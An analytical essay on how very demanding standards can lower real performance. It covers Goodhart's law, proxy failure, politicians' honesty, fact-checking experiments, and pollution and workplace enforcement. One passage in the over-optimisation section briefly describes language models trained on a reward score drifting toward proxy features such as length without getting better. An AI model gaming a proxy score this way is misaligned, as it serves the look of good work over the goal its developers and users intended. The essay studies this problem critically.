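# When demanding an ideal standard makes real performance worse

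## Standards, proxies and four ways a high bar can backfire

A standard is a level of conduct that somebody demands of somebody else, with a reward for reaching it or a penalty for missing it. A more demanding standard often gets more out of people, as is usually assumed. But in some cases in public policy, management, moral philosophy and machine learning, demanding the best conceivable result seems to produce a worse result than a modest demand would have. *The Perversity of High Standards*, an essay mainly about the honesty of politicians, calls such standards "perverse". A perverse standard is one whose level reduces the conduct it was meant to promote.

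Suppose a health ministry wants hospital patients to get good treatment soon after they arrive. This is its target. The target is hard to observe from an office, so the ministry relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in, which in this case is the share of patients who see a doctor within four hours. It then sets a standard on the proxy, say 95 per cent, and withholds money from any hospital that falls short. An ideal standard would be the best conceivable level, here 100 per cent. Hardly any hospital could reach that, since one bad night in the flu season is enough to miss it. Compliance means reaching the required level on the proxy, so a hospital can comply without doing much for its patients, or fall short even though it treats them rather well.

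### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Discussions of standards that backfire usually start from Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account apparently by Goodhart himself and reposted by a blog on central banking, explains where the law came from. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, because they could hope to manage it and because it had moved with national income and hence with inflation. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to choose the measure with the steadiest record. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of that, but the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen.

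At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law to fit the facts, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The account describes the line as a throwaway joke based on limited observation, and refers readers to a later reprint, Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), for the original text.

The version that most people know is broader and came from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, had the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), gave it its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (The word "target" in both sentences means a number to hit. In the vocabulary of the hospital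 example that is a standard on a proxy, and the target is the good treatment behind it.)

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a parallel claim about social statistics in the same decade as Goodhart, and arguably before him. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was policing, where a force under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes can raise that share by failing to record complaints. Goodhart and Strathern were writing about a measure that stops being informative, but the second half of Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured can itself get worse.

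### Why the measure fails

Goodhart's remark does not give the cause of the collapse, and later writers have found more than one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) provides the standard classification. In its basic set-up, a regulator has a true goal G but can observe only a metric M. The regulator picks a threshold c and permits only states of the world in which M is at least c. Raising the standard means raising c, which can go wrong in four ways.

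- **Regressional.** Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage, however well it did in a breeze.
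- **Causal.** The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. If planners crowd windmills into a windy area, the windmills change the wind, and the old readings no longer predict the power.
- **Adversarial.** Other people with aims of their own exploit the metric. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant themselves treat as possibly legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

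These differ in how much damage they do. In the simplest regressional case, M equals G plus random noise. If G and the noise are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, a candidate who scores three points above average on M will, on average, be only one and a half points above average on G. G still rises as the threshold rises, so a high bar with this fault alone delivers less than it seems to promise but does not make anything worse. In the story of the bred cobras, however, there are more snakes at the end than there were before the bounty.

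El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalize this difference in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it becomes harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When such errors are not so rare, the highest scores may be mostly due to error, and stricter selection can then work against the goal.

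The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes two parts of the fourfold scheme. It argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The first complaint looks fair, since the category covers everything from a bounty hunter to a rival with no interest in the metric for its own sake. The second is less convincing. Central banks chose, from several measures of money, the one with the steadiest past record. That record probably owed something to luck, so the measure was likely to become less steady even if nobody changed their behaviour.

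### Four routes from a high bar to a worse result

The classification explains how measures fail. Separately, there seem to be four main ways an ideal standard can lower performance, which can be illustrated with invented figures for the hospital.

The simplest is drop-out, in which people give up on the standard because meeting it isn't worth it to them or because they cannot meet it at all. Suppose that the hospital would see 80 per cent of patients within four hours if left alone, and that the ministry fines it £2 million for missing the standard. Reaching 95 per cent costs £1 million in extra staff, reaching 99 per cent costs £1.8 million, and reaching 100 per cent costs £10 million. Managers who look only at the money will meet a standard of 95 or 99 per cent. If the ministry raises it to 100, they will pay the fine and the hospital will fall back to 80. In general, the cost of compliance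 rises with the standard while the penalty stays the same, so a standard set so high that the cost exceeds the penalty brings no improvement.

Much of this depends on the penalty being the same for a near miss as for a total failure. If the fine were £100,000 for each percentage point short of 100, the same managers would still reach about 95, because each point up to there costs roughly £67,000 and each of the next four costs £200,000. Real managers and doctors also have professional pride, which would keep performance from falling as far.

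Gaming means satisfying the proxy in ways that do not serve the target. A well-known case occurred in English hospitals after the government imposed a four-hour limit on emergency department waits. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, from the research foundation ISRF, summarises findings by the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood. Hospitals drafted extra staff into the emergency department and cancelled scheduled operations while officials were measuring waits. They kept patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission. They also put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. These tactics improved the figures, and the cancelled operations were a real loss to patients. But four hours is far from an ideal standard, and these findings do not show whether a six-hour limit would have led to less gaming.

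Over-optimisation happens when people push a proxy so far that the target, which at first improved with it, gets worse. A hospital might cut its waits first by reorganising the front desk, which helps everyone, and then by shortening each examination until doctors begin to miss things. This requires no dishonesty, since the staff may believe throughout that they are doing what the ministry wants. Engineers who train language models on a score have seen the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a milder, related problem in which good answers are long only because they are informative, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

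The last route is partial approximation, where people sincerely move towards an ideal, get part of the way, and end up worse off than when they began. For example, an emergency department without queues depends on free beds in the wards. If a hospital moves patients promptly out of the waiting room without having those beds, they end up in a corridor, where fewer nurses can watch them. When some condition of the ideal can't be met, economists call the best available outcome the "second best", and it need not look much like the ideal with a piece missing.

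### A wrong measure and a wrong level

Goodhart's law covers gaming and over-optimisation. Both need a gap between the proxy and the target, and both get worse as people put more effort into the proxy. Drop-out can happen without that gap. Even if the ministry could measure exactly how good and how prompt each patient's treatment was, the hospital would face the same costs and benefits, and its managers would still pay the fine when the standard was 100 per cent, because the standard is set too high. Partial approximation can also occur under perfect measurement, in which case the measurements would show the decline.

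This may be why the fourfold scheme does not include drop-out. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, the regulator selects among states that already exist. In their model of the cobra bounty, the agent's new goal is the old goal plus the regulator's metric, so the agent gains from every extra unit of the metric. Neither model includes someone who decides that the threshold is too far off and gives up.

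*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) keeps the two faults separate in a computer simulation of people who compete on a proxy, as scientists do on publications. Braganza represents the quality of the proxy as the angle between proxy and goal, and the information in the proxy as the cosine of that angle. At 0 degrees the proxy is perfect. At 90 degrees work aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90 degrees it does harm. The intensity of competition is an independent setting, defined as the fraction of people who lose, so at 0.9 only the top tenth are safe.

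Effort in these simulations was highest at intermediate competition and fell when competition was very mild or very intense, a pattern that Braganza says also appears in laboratory contests. This suggests drop-out but doesn't prove it, because competitors face a ranking rather than a fixed bar. Braganza also gave the simulated competitors an S-shaped sensitivity to success and failure, which may partly explain the peak.

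A wrong measure and a wrong level need different remedies. Better data and surprise inspections help against a wrong measure but not a wrong level, for which the ministry has to lower the bar, grade the penalties or pay more for success. But too high a bar can also lead people to exploit a weak measure. Suppose that faking the figures costs the hospital's managers the equivalent of £1.9 million, counting the risk of exposure and a bad conscience. At 95 or 99 per cent, honest compliance is cheaper, so they comply. At 100 per cent, faking is cheaper than either the £10 million or the fine, so they fake, even though the measure is no easier to fake than before.

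### What would count as evidence

A high failure rate shows very little by itself. Every hospital in a country might miss a 100 per cent standard even though the average has risen from 80 to 97 per cent since the ministry introduced it, and patients are better off. Showing that a standard is perverse requires comparing it with a lower one applied to similar hospitals, with the same proxy and the same penalty. Comparing it with no standard isn't enough, because a standard of 100 per cent might do better than nothing and still do worse than one of 95.

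The comparison also has to use a measure other than the proxy, or gaming will look like success. Braganza points out that a proxy's corruption can go unnoticed for as long as everyone judges the system by that proxy, and that other measures stay fairly reliable while little depends on them. For the hospital, these might be deaths or return visits within a month, provided that nobody's budget depends on them.

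Finally, the overall effect of a high standard depends on whose performance is averaged. *The Perversity of High Standards* concedes that a lower standard weakens the incentive for exceptionally good conduct. The same demanding standard might raise the best hospitals from 95 per cent to 99 while weaker ones give up. Whether overall performance falls then depends on how many hospitals are in each group and how much their performance changes.

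## Politicians judged by perfect honesty

*The Perversity of High Standards*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that many voters in Western democracies hold politicians to a standard of honesty so strict that it gives politicians a reason to lie. Politicians who miss the standard get a bad reputation and may lose their seats. This is the main case in the post, whose newest reference is a newspaper article from 29 November 2019.

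### The argument and a worked example

The essay starts from the rule behind drop-out, that a rational agent follows a standard only if the benefit, including any penalty avoided, exceeds the cost. (The essay's opening sentence has this backwards, with the benefit "less than" the cost, but the sentence after it makes the intended direction clear.)

People often say that politicians are "all corrupt" or "all liars". The essay treats this as a sign that they hold politicians to exceptionally high standards, perhaps without realising it. They might count any donation from a large donor as corruption, or call somebody a liar for one false statement. This standard is hard to meet, because a politician who never bends a fact is a good deal less persuasive. Meeting it also takes luck, since an honest mistake is enough to fail. Politicians who expect to be called liars anyway have little reason to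 avoid much worse deception.

Suppose a candidate can campaign in four ways. Scrupulous honesty wins no extra votes, occasional exaggeration wins 2,000, regular distortion 5,000 and constant fabrication 6,000. Voters have a single label, "liar", which they apply to anyone who makes even one false statement, and a candidate who gets it loses 5,000 votes. Anyone who misleads on purpose is certain to get it. A scrupulous candidate still has a 60 per cent chance of making a false statement by mistake during the campaign, and so loses 3,000 votes on average.

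Now suppose the same voters have three labels. A politician labeled "careless" loses 500 votes, and the label covers honest mistakes and occasional exaggeration. One labeled "misleading" loses 4,000, and the label covers regular distortion. One labeled "liar" still loses 5,000, but the label applies only to constant fabrication.

| Conduct | Votes won by deception | Net votes, one label | Net votes, three labels |
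|---|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous honesty | 0 | −3,000 | −300 |
| Occasional exaggeration | 2,000 | −3,000 | 1,500 |
| Regular distortion | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Constant fabrication | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With one label the candidate does best by lying constantly, because after the first lie every further lie is free. With three labels the best choice is occasional exaggeration, although the worst penalty has not changed. This depends on the gaps between the grades. If "misleading" cost only 3,000 votes, regular distortion would bring in 2,000 and the candidate would choose that instead. (A whole population of agents with different costs would respond more gradually, as in economists' models of firms under pollution limits.)

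The essay adds that the candidate's opponents will look like liars too. If both candidates in a two-way election are labelled liars, a voter who dislikes liars can't punish one by switching to the other, and can only stay at home. The label may then put neither candidate at a disadvantage, which would make the incentive to lie even stronger than in the table.

### Whether voters judge this way

The essay links to surveys and press reports to support its picture of voters, including a 2018 report that an overwhelming majority of Australians think their federal politicians are corrupt. These sources show that people have a low opinion of politicians, but that could be because voters' standards are severe or because politicians behave badly. They also don't show whether voters judge a politician who makes one false statement as harshly as one who makes a hundred.

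Research on corruption is more relevant, because it examines how voters respond to news about a particular politician. *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues, 2016) summarises several such studies. In Brazil, the federal government audited local governments at random, and mayors exposed as corrupt lost electoral support. Brazilians in another study gave less support to a hypothetical politician when they learned that he was corrupt, even if he performed well in office. In Mexico, researchers found that distributing information about a corrupt incumbent reduced both turnout and support for the incumbent.

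If voters had written off all politicians, news that one mayor was corrupt should have made little difference to them. So the Brazilian results count against the essay's premise, at least in its extreme form. The lower turnout in Mexico fits the essay better, since some voters apparently gave up on the election instead of switching to a rival. But these studies are about corruption, and as summarised they do not compare the penalty for a small offence with the penalty for a large one, which is the comparison the argument most needs.

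The essay's other evidence is the success of Donald Trump and, to a lesser degree, Boris Johnson. It suggests that Trump could shrug off accusations of corruption because his voters already thought his opponents and the whole political system were crooked. Partisan loyalty would explain this about as well. Even if the essay's explanation is right, the high standard may have affected who won more than how truthful politicians were. It need not have made Trump any less truthful. Because everyone fails the standard, it may have taken away the advantage that a more honest rival would otherwise have had.

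### Whether politicians respond to the threat of exposure

The argument also assumes that politicians adjust how honest they are according to what they gain from it. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) tested something close to this assumption in a field experiment on 1,169 state legislators in nine American states. In each state, a local affiliate of PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, was rating politicians' statements on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire".

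The researchers randomly assigned the legislators to three groups before the November 2012 election. One group received three letters between August and October. The letters reminded them that PolitiFact was active in their state, described how a bad rating could hurt their reputation and chances of re-election, and gave two examples of "pants on fire" verdicts. The letters also warned that politicians who lie put their careers at risk, "but only when those lies are exposed" (Poynter, 2013). A second group received letters that mentioned only a study of the accuracy of politicians' statements, to account for any change in behavior that came just from being watched. The third group received no letters. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so the main analysis combines them.

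By election day PolitiFact had given a rating of "half true" or worse to 4 of the warned legislators (1.0 per cent) and 14 of the others (1.8 per cent). A research assistant who did not know which legislators had been warned also searched press articles and blogs, and found criticism of factual claims made by 1 warned legislator and 8 others. On the two measures combined, 1.3 per cent of the warned legislators and 2.8 per cent of the others had been criticised for inaccuracy, a reduction of about 55 per cent.

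The percentages are based on 5 people in one group and 22 in the other. Three more cases among the warned legislators would have halved the gap. The p-value for the combined measure is 0.028 on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double it, to just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone was not significant even on the one-sided test. I would not rely much on the exact size of the effect, though its direction is plausible.

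The warned legislators do not seem to have spoken less in public than the others. PolitiFact rated about as many of them, the press mentioned them about as often, and their websites were about as long. They may still have made fewer specific claims, but the researchers did not measure this. That would be a mild form of gaming, since vague speech is hard to fact-check and not necessarily more honest.

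If the effect is real, it supports the assumption that politicians respond to penalties. It fits less well with the idea that they have given up on honesty, because legislators who expected to be called liars whatever they said would have had no reason to react to a letter. But the experiment changed how clearly legislators saw the penalty, not the standard they were held to, so it can't show whether a stricter standard would have made them more honest or less.

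State legislators may also be unusually sensitive to fact-checking. Nyhan and Reifler chose them partly because they get little press coverage, so one bad story is a large share of what voters read about them. By contrast, a pollster for a presidential candidate said in 2012 that the campaign would not be "dictated by fact checkers". Drop-out seems more likely among politicians of that rank, because one more bad rating adds little to a long record. The essay's own examples are politicians of that rank. Nyhan and Reifler accept that politicians might become less sensitive to fact-checking if it were more common, but they expect wider checking to make politicians more cautious overall.

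### When people hear that corruption is widespread

Calling all politicians corrupt might also make the people who hear it more willing to take part in bribery. Corbacho and colleagues explain how, using a model in which the police stop a driver for a traffic offence. A driver who offers a bribe to an honest officer risks a further penalty, and an officer who asks an honest driver for a bribe risks a complaint. The more corrupt each believes the other to be, the safer it seems to offer or ask for a bribe. The model has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody is willing to take part in bribery and one in which nobody is. If people are cynical enough, the corrupt outcome can follow even where penalties are strong and most people find bribery distasteful.

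To test the role of beliefs, the researchers surveyed 4,200 adults in and around San José, Costa Rica, in 2013 and 2014. One randomly chosen group saw a flyer showing that the share of Costa Ricans who had witnessed an act of corruption had risen from 16 per cent in 2006 to 24 per cent in 2011. Another saw a flyer about how few people went to jail for armed assault, and a control group saw no flyer. Later in the interview, interviewers asked everyone whether they would bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket.

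Because people may lie about this, the survey first asked indirectly. Respondents saw two statements, one that their mother was born in October, November or December and one that they would be willing to pay the bribe. They gave answer A if both statements or neither was true, and answer B if exactly one was. The interviewer could not tell from either answer whether a respondent would pay the bribe. About 26.4 per cent of mothers were born in those months, so if nobody were willing to bribe, 73.6 per cent of respondents would answer A. If 27 per cent were willing, the figure would be about 61 per cent. The researchers could therefore estimate the share of people willing to bribe from the share who answered A. They combined this estimate with answers to a direct question at the end of the interview.

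On the combined measure, 35 per cent of those who saw the corruption flyer were willing to bribe, compared with 27 per cent of the control group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 1 to 15 percentage points. Two other statistical models of the same answers gave differences of 5 and 4 points. The difference was 6 points on the hidden question alone and 3 on the direct question alone, neither statistically significant. The flyer about armed assault had no significant effect, so bad news about the state in general does not seem to explain the greater willingness to bribe.

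This evidence shows what citizens say they would do, not how politicians behave. The flyer also reported a rise in corruption rather than applying a stricter definition of it. A very strict standard could have a similar effect, because counting more conduct as corrupt would make corruption look more common, but the experiment did not test this. Corbacho and colleagues would not expect the same result in countries with a long-standing reputation for clean government, but they do worry about campaigns that tell the public that many officials take bribes. The Brazilian audits, by contrast, exposed particular mayors, whom voters could then punish. Publicity may well do more good when it helps people tell one politician from another.

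### Lowering the bar, raising the reward and grading

The essay's simplest remedy is a lower standard. In the worked example, voters could keep the single label but reserve it for regular distortion or worse. Occasional exaggeration would then bring the candidate 2,000 votes and constant fabrication still only 1,000, so the candidate would go no further than occasional exaggeration. But a candidate who could gain even 100 votes by exaggerating would now do so. The essay's example of the good conduct at risk is avoiding statements that are technically true but misleading. The lower standard would also be hard to introduce, because nobody can change the standard of millions of voters by decree, as a ministry can for a hospital.

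Voters could instead encourage honesty by increasing the penalty for getting the label. Let L be the number of votes a candidate loses for getting it, and q the chance that a scrupulous candidate gets it through an honest mistake. The scrupulous candidate loses qL votes on average, while a constant liar gains a net 6,000 − L. Honesty is the better choice only if (1 − q)L is greater than 6,000. If q is zero, a penalty just above 6,000 votes is enough. If q is 60 per cent, as in the example, the penalty must exceed 15,000 votes, and at 90 per cent it must exceed 60,000. If nobody can avoid the label, no penalty is large enough.

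*The Perversity of High Standards* makes both points without the algebra. Some politicians cannot meet a very demanding standard at all, and voters may be unable to pay enough to those who can. The most that one voter can offer is perhaps a vote, some hours of campaigning and a small donation, and even thousands of such voters may not cover the cost. The essay's example of success is Bernie Sanders, whose campaign refused large donations and received a flood of small ones from people who admired the refusal. That rule was probably easier to reward than perfect honesty because a campaign can be fairly sure of keeping it. (A footnote also counts a lower penalty for non-compliance as a way of raising the reward. By the essay's own rule this would weaken the incentive to comply, unless the lower penalty applied only to near misses.)

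The essay argues for a graded standard, with larger rewards for better conduct. In the example with three labels, a candidate who could gain only 100 votes by exaggerating would stay scrupulous, because the "careless" label would lose them more votes than that. So grading can discourage the worst conduct without removing every reason to be better than average. But grading adds complexity, and a clear standard is easier for politicians to follow and for voters to enforce, so the essay recommends keeping the finer grades for the conduct that matters most.

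Grades for honesty become more complex if they take motives into account. A commentary in Project Syndicate argues that leaders' intentions matter, and that purely self-serving deception is worse than deception that may benefit others. It mentions Franklin Roosevelt, who lied about a German attack on an American destroyer to overcome resistance to helping Britain. Many people would accept that distinction, but voters can count false statements more easily than they can judge the motives behind them.

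PolitiFact's scale shows that professionals can work with six grades. Nyhan and Reifler cite an analysis that found very high agreement between the leading fact-checkers when they rated the same or similar claims. Voters may not distinguish the grades as carefully. For their main analysis, Nyhan and Reifler reduced the scale to two categories and counted "half true" as a negative rating, which was reasonable for their purposes. A rival's campaign advertisement can merge the grades less carefully, and if voters then hear only that a fact-checker faulted the candidate, they again have just one label to judge the candidate by.

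## Pollution and workplace limits with weak enforcement

A legal limit on pollution is a simpler standard than a voter's idea of honesty. The law sets the limit, an agency inspects, and a firm that exceeds the limit may face a fine. But agencies rarely have the staff to inspect every firm, and legislatures often restrict the fines. Economists have therefore asked how strict a limit should be when some firms are likely to ignore it.

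Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, summarises a 1979 analysis by W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser of an agency with a fixed budget and a ceiling on the fines it can impose. They concluded that if some firms might not comply, the agency should usually set a less strict standard than it would if it could count on every firm. A stricter standard makes some firms stop complying, and since the agency can't respond with more inspections or bigger fines, it can only lower the standard.

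### When a stricter limit removes less pollution

Suppose every firm produces one unit of pollution and the law requires each to remove a fraction s of it. Firms that comply remove s, and the rest remove nothing and risk a fine. The average amount removed per firm, which economists call average abatement, is then s multiplied by the share of firms that comply.

Raising the required abatement, s, makes the firms that still comply abate more, but the firms that stop complying no longer abate at all. For a small increase in s, average abatement falls if the share of firms complying falls by a larger percentage than s rises. If F(s) is that share, average abatement is s × F(s), and its slope is F(s) + s × F′(s). The first term is the gain from firms that keep complying, and the second, which is negative, is the loss from firms that stop.

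Suppose compliance costs a firm θs², where θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across firms. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998) surveys models of this type, in which a firm that cares only about profit complies if the cost is no greater than the expected fine. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose it is 0.25, as with a fine of 1 and a one-in-four chance of getting caught.

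When s is 0.5, even the firm with the highest costs can comply for 0.25, so all firms comply and average abatement is 0.5. When s is 1, complying costs θ, so only the quarter of firms with θ up to 0.25 comply, and average abatement is 0.25. Doubling the standard has halved the pollution removed. Above 0.5, the share of firms complying is 0.25/s², so a 1 per cent rise in s reduces the number of complying firms by about 2 per cent.

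The result depends a good deal on compliance costs. If compliance cost θs instead of θs², the share of firms complying would fall in inverse proportion to s, and average abatement would be 0.25 at every standard from 0.25 to 1. If three quarters of the firms could remove all their pollution at almost no cost, moving the standard from 0.5 to 1 would raise average abatement to at least 0.75, even if every other firm stopped complying. A strict limit is most likely to backfire where many firms are barely willing to comply with the present one.

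Viscusi and Zeckhauser also take the cost of abatement into account in their advice. If each unit of abatement is worth 1 to the public, the best standard under full compliance is 1, which brings a benefit of 1 per firm at an average cost of 0.5. With an expected fine of 0.25, the best standard is 0.5. The net benefit per firm is 0.375 at that standard, but only about 0.22 at a standard of 1. The stricter standard has a lower net benefit even though the remaining abatement is cheap, since only the firms with the lowest costs still comply.

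### Fines that grow with the shortfall

In this model, as with the hospital's £2 million fine, the fine is the same for a near miss as for a total failure. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that the case for a laxer standard depends on the fine being flat.

If the same firms instead face an expected fine of 0.5 for each unit of shortfall, each firm abates until one more unit would cost as much as it saves in fines. Abating an amount a costs θa², so the firm stops at a = 0.25/θ, or at the standard if that is lower. Raising the standard from 0.5 to 1 now increases average abatement from about 0.42 to about 0.60.

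| Expected fine | Average abatement at s = 0.5 (share complying) | Average abatement at s = 1 (share complying) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 0.25 | 0.50 (100%) | 0.25 (25%) |
| 0.5 per unit of shortfall | 0.42 (50%) | 0.60 (25%) |
| 0.5 per unit of shortfall, never above 0.25 | 0.42 (50%) | 0.25 (25%) |

All the improvement in the second row comes from firms with θ below 0.5, which could stop abating sooner under the lower standard. The others abate 0.25/θ under both standards. Heyes explains this as "marginal deterrence". Once a firm has decided to violate a limit, the size of the violation depends on how fast the penalty rises, not on how large it is. For violators, the limit works like a tax of 0.5 per unit of pollution. The share of firms that comply falls from a half to a quarter even though pollution goes down.

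The last row adds a legal ceiling that stops the expected fine from rising above 0.25. The ceiling makes no difference at a standard of 0.5, because no firm can fall far enough short to reach it. At a standard of 1, every firm with θ above 0.25 does best to abate nothing and pay the maximum, so the outcome is the same as with the flat fine. Jones's reply therefore depends on a penalty that keeps rising with the shortfall.

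Jones reviewed US inspection and penalty policies and found many under which the expected penalty varies with the offence. She concluded that, under recent environmental statutes, an agency short of resources should make its standards stricter to compensate. Cohen suggests this could hold even with a fixed fine, because inspectors can concentrate on serious violations and detect them more easily. He also explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates a civil penalty by taking the money the firm saved by not complying and adding a component for the gravity of the harm.

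But penalties are also capped. *A Balanced Prescription for More Effective Environmental Regulations* (Viscusi, 2023) lists maximums of $51,796 a day and $414,364 in total under the Clean Air Act, and $59,973 a day for each violation under the Clean Water Act. I suspect Jones's model is the better guide to small and medium violations, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser's to firms whose cost of compliance is far above the cap. Those firms are also the most likely to stop complying when a standard is very strict.

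### Low fines and fairly high compliance

Actual fines have often been so low that, on the simple model, hardly any firm should comply with anything expensive. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, is an extreme case. Viscusi (1986), in *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation*, reports that OSHA's penalties averaged $57 per violation and that a typical inspection found fewer than two violations. At the rate of inspection at the time, a given business could expect a visit less than once in two centuries. That works out at an expected fine of less than a dollar a year. (Larger workplaces got more visits. Weighted by the number of workers, the average was once in 34 years.)

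The EPA's fines were larger but still modest, with an average administrative fine of $34,000 in 1995 and a median between $5,000 and $10,000. Yet Cohen cites an average compliance rate of 75 per cent in the American pulp and paper industry between 1982 and 1985. Heyes reports that Britain's Environment Agency put average compliance with numerical limits on trade discharges at 74 per cent.

Some of this compliance may not be real. In 1979 Congress's audit office checked 921 pollution sources that officials believed to be in compliance, and by Cohen's account only 200 were. Heyes puts the figure at 3 per cent for what appears to be the same study. At least one of the reviews must be wrong, but by either figure most of the sources were not complying. Heyes also notes that an agency that inspects less will find fewer violations and so publish a higher compliance rate.

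It still seems unlikely that the high rates are entirely an illusion, and economists have proposed several reasons why firms might comply when fines are low. One is that an agency can inspect or punish firms more severely if they failed their last inspection, so firms comply partly to avoid that treatment. Firms may also overestimate the chance of an inspection, as small producers of hazardous waste did in one survey that Cohen mentions. Customers and neighbours may punish polluters, and many managers may think they ought to obey the law.

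The full penalty for a violation is therefore larger than the fine, and firms will comply with a stricter limit than they would if the fine were the only penalty. But these other motives may weaken if the limit becomes too strict. A firm that expects to fail every inspection will be on the bad list whatever it does, so the list gives it no reason to improve. Cohen also summarises research from sociology and public policy in which people comply more when they think a rule is legitimate and fairly applied. If managers believe that nobody could meet a limit, they may well stop feeling obliged to try.

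### Agencies that write fewer rules

Regulators, like firms, can give up on a strict standard. In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), Mendeloff argued that American agencies had set very strict limits on a few toxic substances and, partly for that reason, none on many others. He recommended writing more rules and making each one less strict.

The arithmetic is similar to that in the worked example, but with the number of substances regulated replacing the share of firms complying. Mendeloff compares an agency that issues one rule a year, cutting exposure to a substance by 95 per cent, with one that issues five, each cutting exposure to a different substance by 50 per cent. If the substances are equally harmful and the harm is proportional to exposure, the second agency prevents more than two and a half times as much harm. Its rules probably also cost less per death prevented,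 because the last reductions in exposure are usually the most expensive.

Mendeloff gives several ways strictness slows an agency down. OSHA typically looked for the strictest limit that would survive in court. Such a limit took more evidence, staff and time to defend, and it gave industry more reason to sue. The only major OSHA rule that industry did not challenge was the 1977 limit on acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, and that rule stopped short of what was technically possible. The public may also have an unspoken cap on how much it will let regulators make firms spend. People who accept a rule that costs $1 billion a year and prevents 100 fatal cancers would probably object to spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer prevented is the same.

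His clearest example is hazardous air pollution. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list dangerous air pollutants and set limits that protected public health "with an ample margin of safety", without regard to cost. A substance that causes cancer may have no safe level above zero, so a literal reading could have forced the agency to shut down whole industries. By 1981 the EPA had regulated four substances: asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride. It had listed three more, and another 36 remained under study with no prospect of regulation.

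The clearest example of this hesitation is vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastics. According to an account by David Doniger that Mendeloff cites, the EPA did not want to flout the wording of the law or close the industries involved. It put off setting a limit for almost three years after the discovery that vinyl chloride causes cancer in humans. During that time, the country's strictest air pollution mandate gave people no protection from vinyl chloride.

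This is reasonable evidence that a demanding law delayed one rule, but weaker evidence for the general thesis. Mendeloff himself describes the argument as strong in concept and the empirical case as much weaker. Both agencies were new, short of good staff, and unsure about the health effects of many chemicals, and any of these could explain a backlog. OSHA, whose mandate was a little less strict, had regulated 23 health hazards by then, which gives the thesis some support. But it dealt with 14 of them in a single proceeding that set no exposure limits, and the two agencies differed in many other ways.

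Congress rewrote Section 112 of the Clean Air Act in 1990. The new version based the first round of limits on what the better-controlled plants already achieved, but it also gave the EPA a long list of pollutants and deadlines. The change is therefore hard to use as a test of Mendeloff's thesis, because deadlines might make an agency work faster however strict the limits are.

An agency can also write a strict rule and then fail to enforce it. Cohen describes a model in which voters demand severe environmental laws because they can't easily see what the laws cost, and get lax enforcement because they can't easily see that either. Another model predicts that officials will enforce a rule less strictly against a plant if compliance is very expensive or the plant might close, since its workers and neighbours would protest. If that is right, the expected fine, which the worked example treats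 as fixed, is lower for the firms with the highest costs, and they stop complying sooner than the official penalties would suggest.

### Cotton dust

Dust from raw cotton can damage the lungs of textile workers, and OSHA set a limit on it in the 1970s. The industry went to court, arguing that OSHA should have weighed the benefits of the limit against its costs. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the limit. Viscusi explains that the court read the word "feasible" in the safety law to mean "capable of being done", which ruled out weighing costs against benefits.

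Mendeloff, writing soon after the ruling, thought it might reduce OSHA's contribution to workers' health, because an agency that had to regulate more strictly than it wanted to would become even more reluctant to start on new substances. This prediction is hard to check because it concerns rules that OSHA might never write. Viscusi does describe little new activity on safety standards in the following years, but that was also a period of budget cuts under a president who had promised to reduce regulation.

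More is known about what happened inside the textile mills, and it doesn't fit the drop-out model. By 1983, many employers had brought dust levels well below the legal limit, according to a consultants' report for OSHA that Viscusi cites, even though firms expected to pay just $57 per violation.

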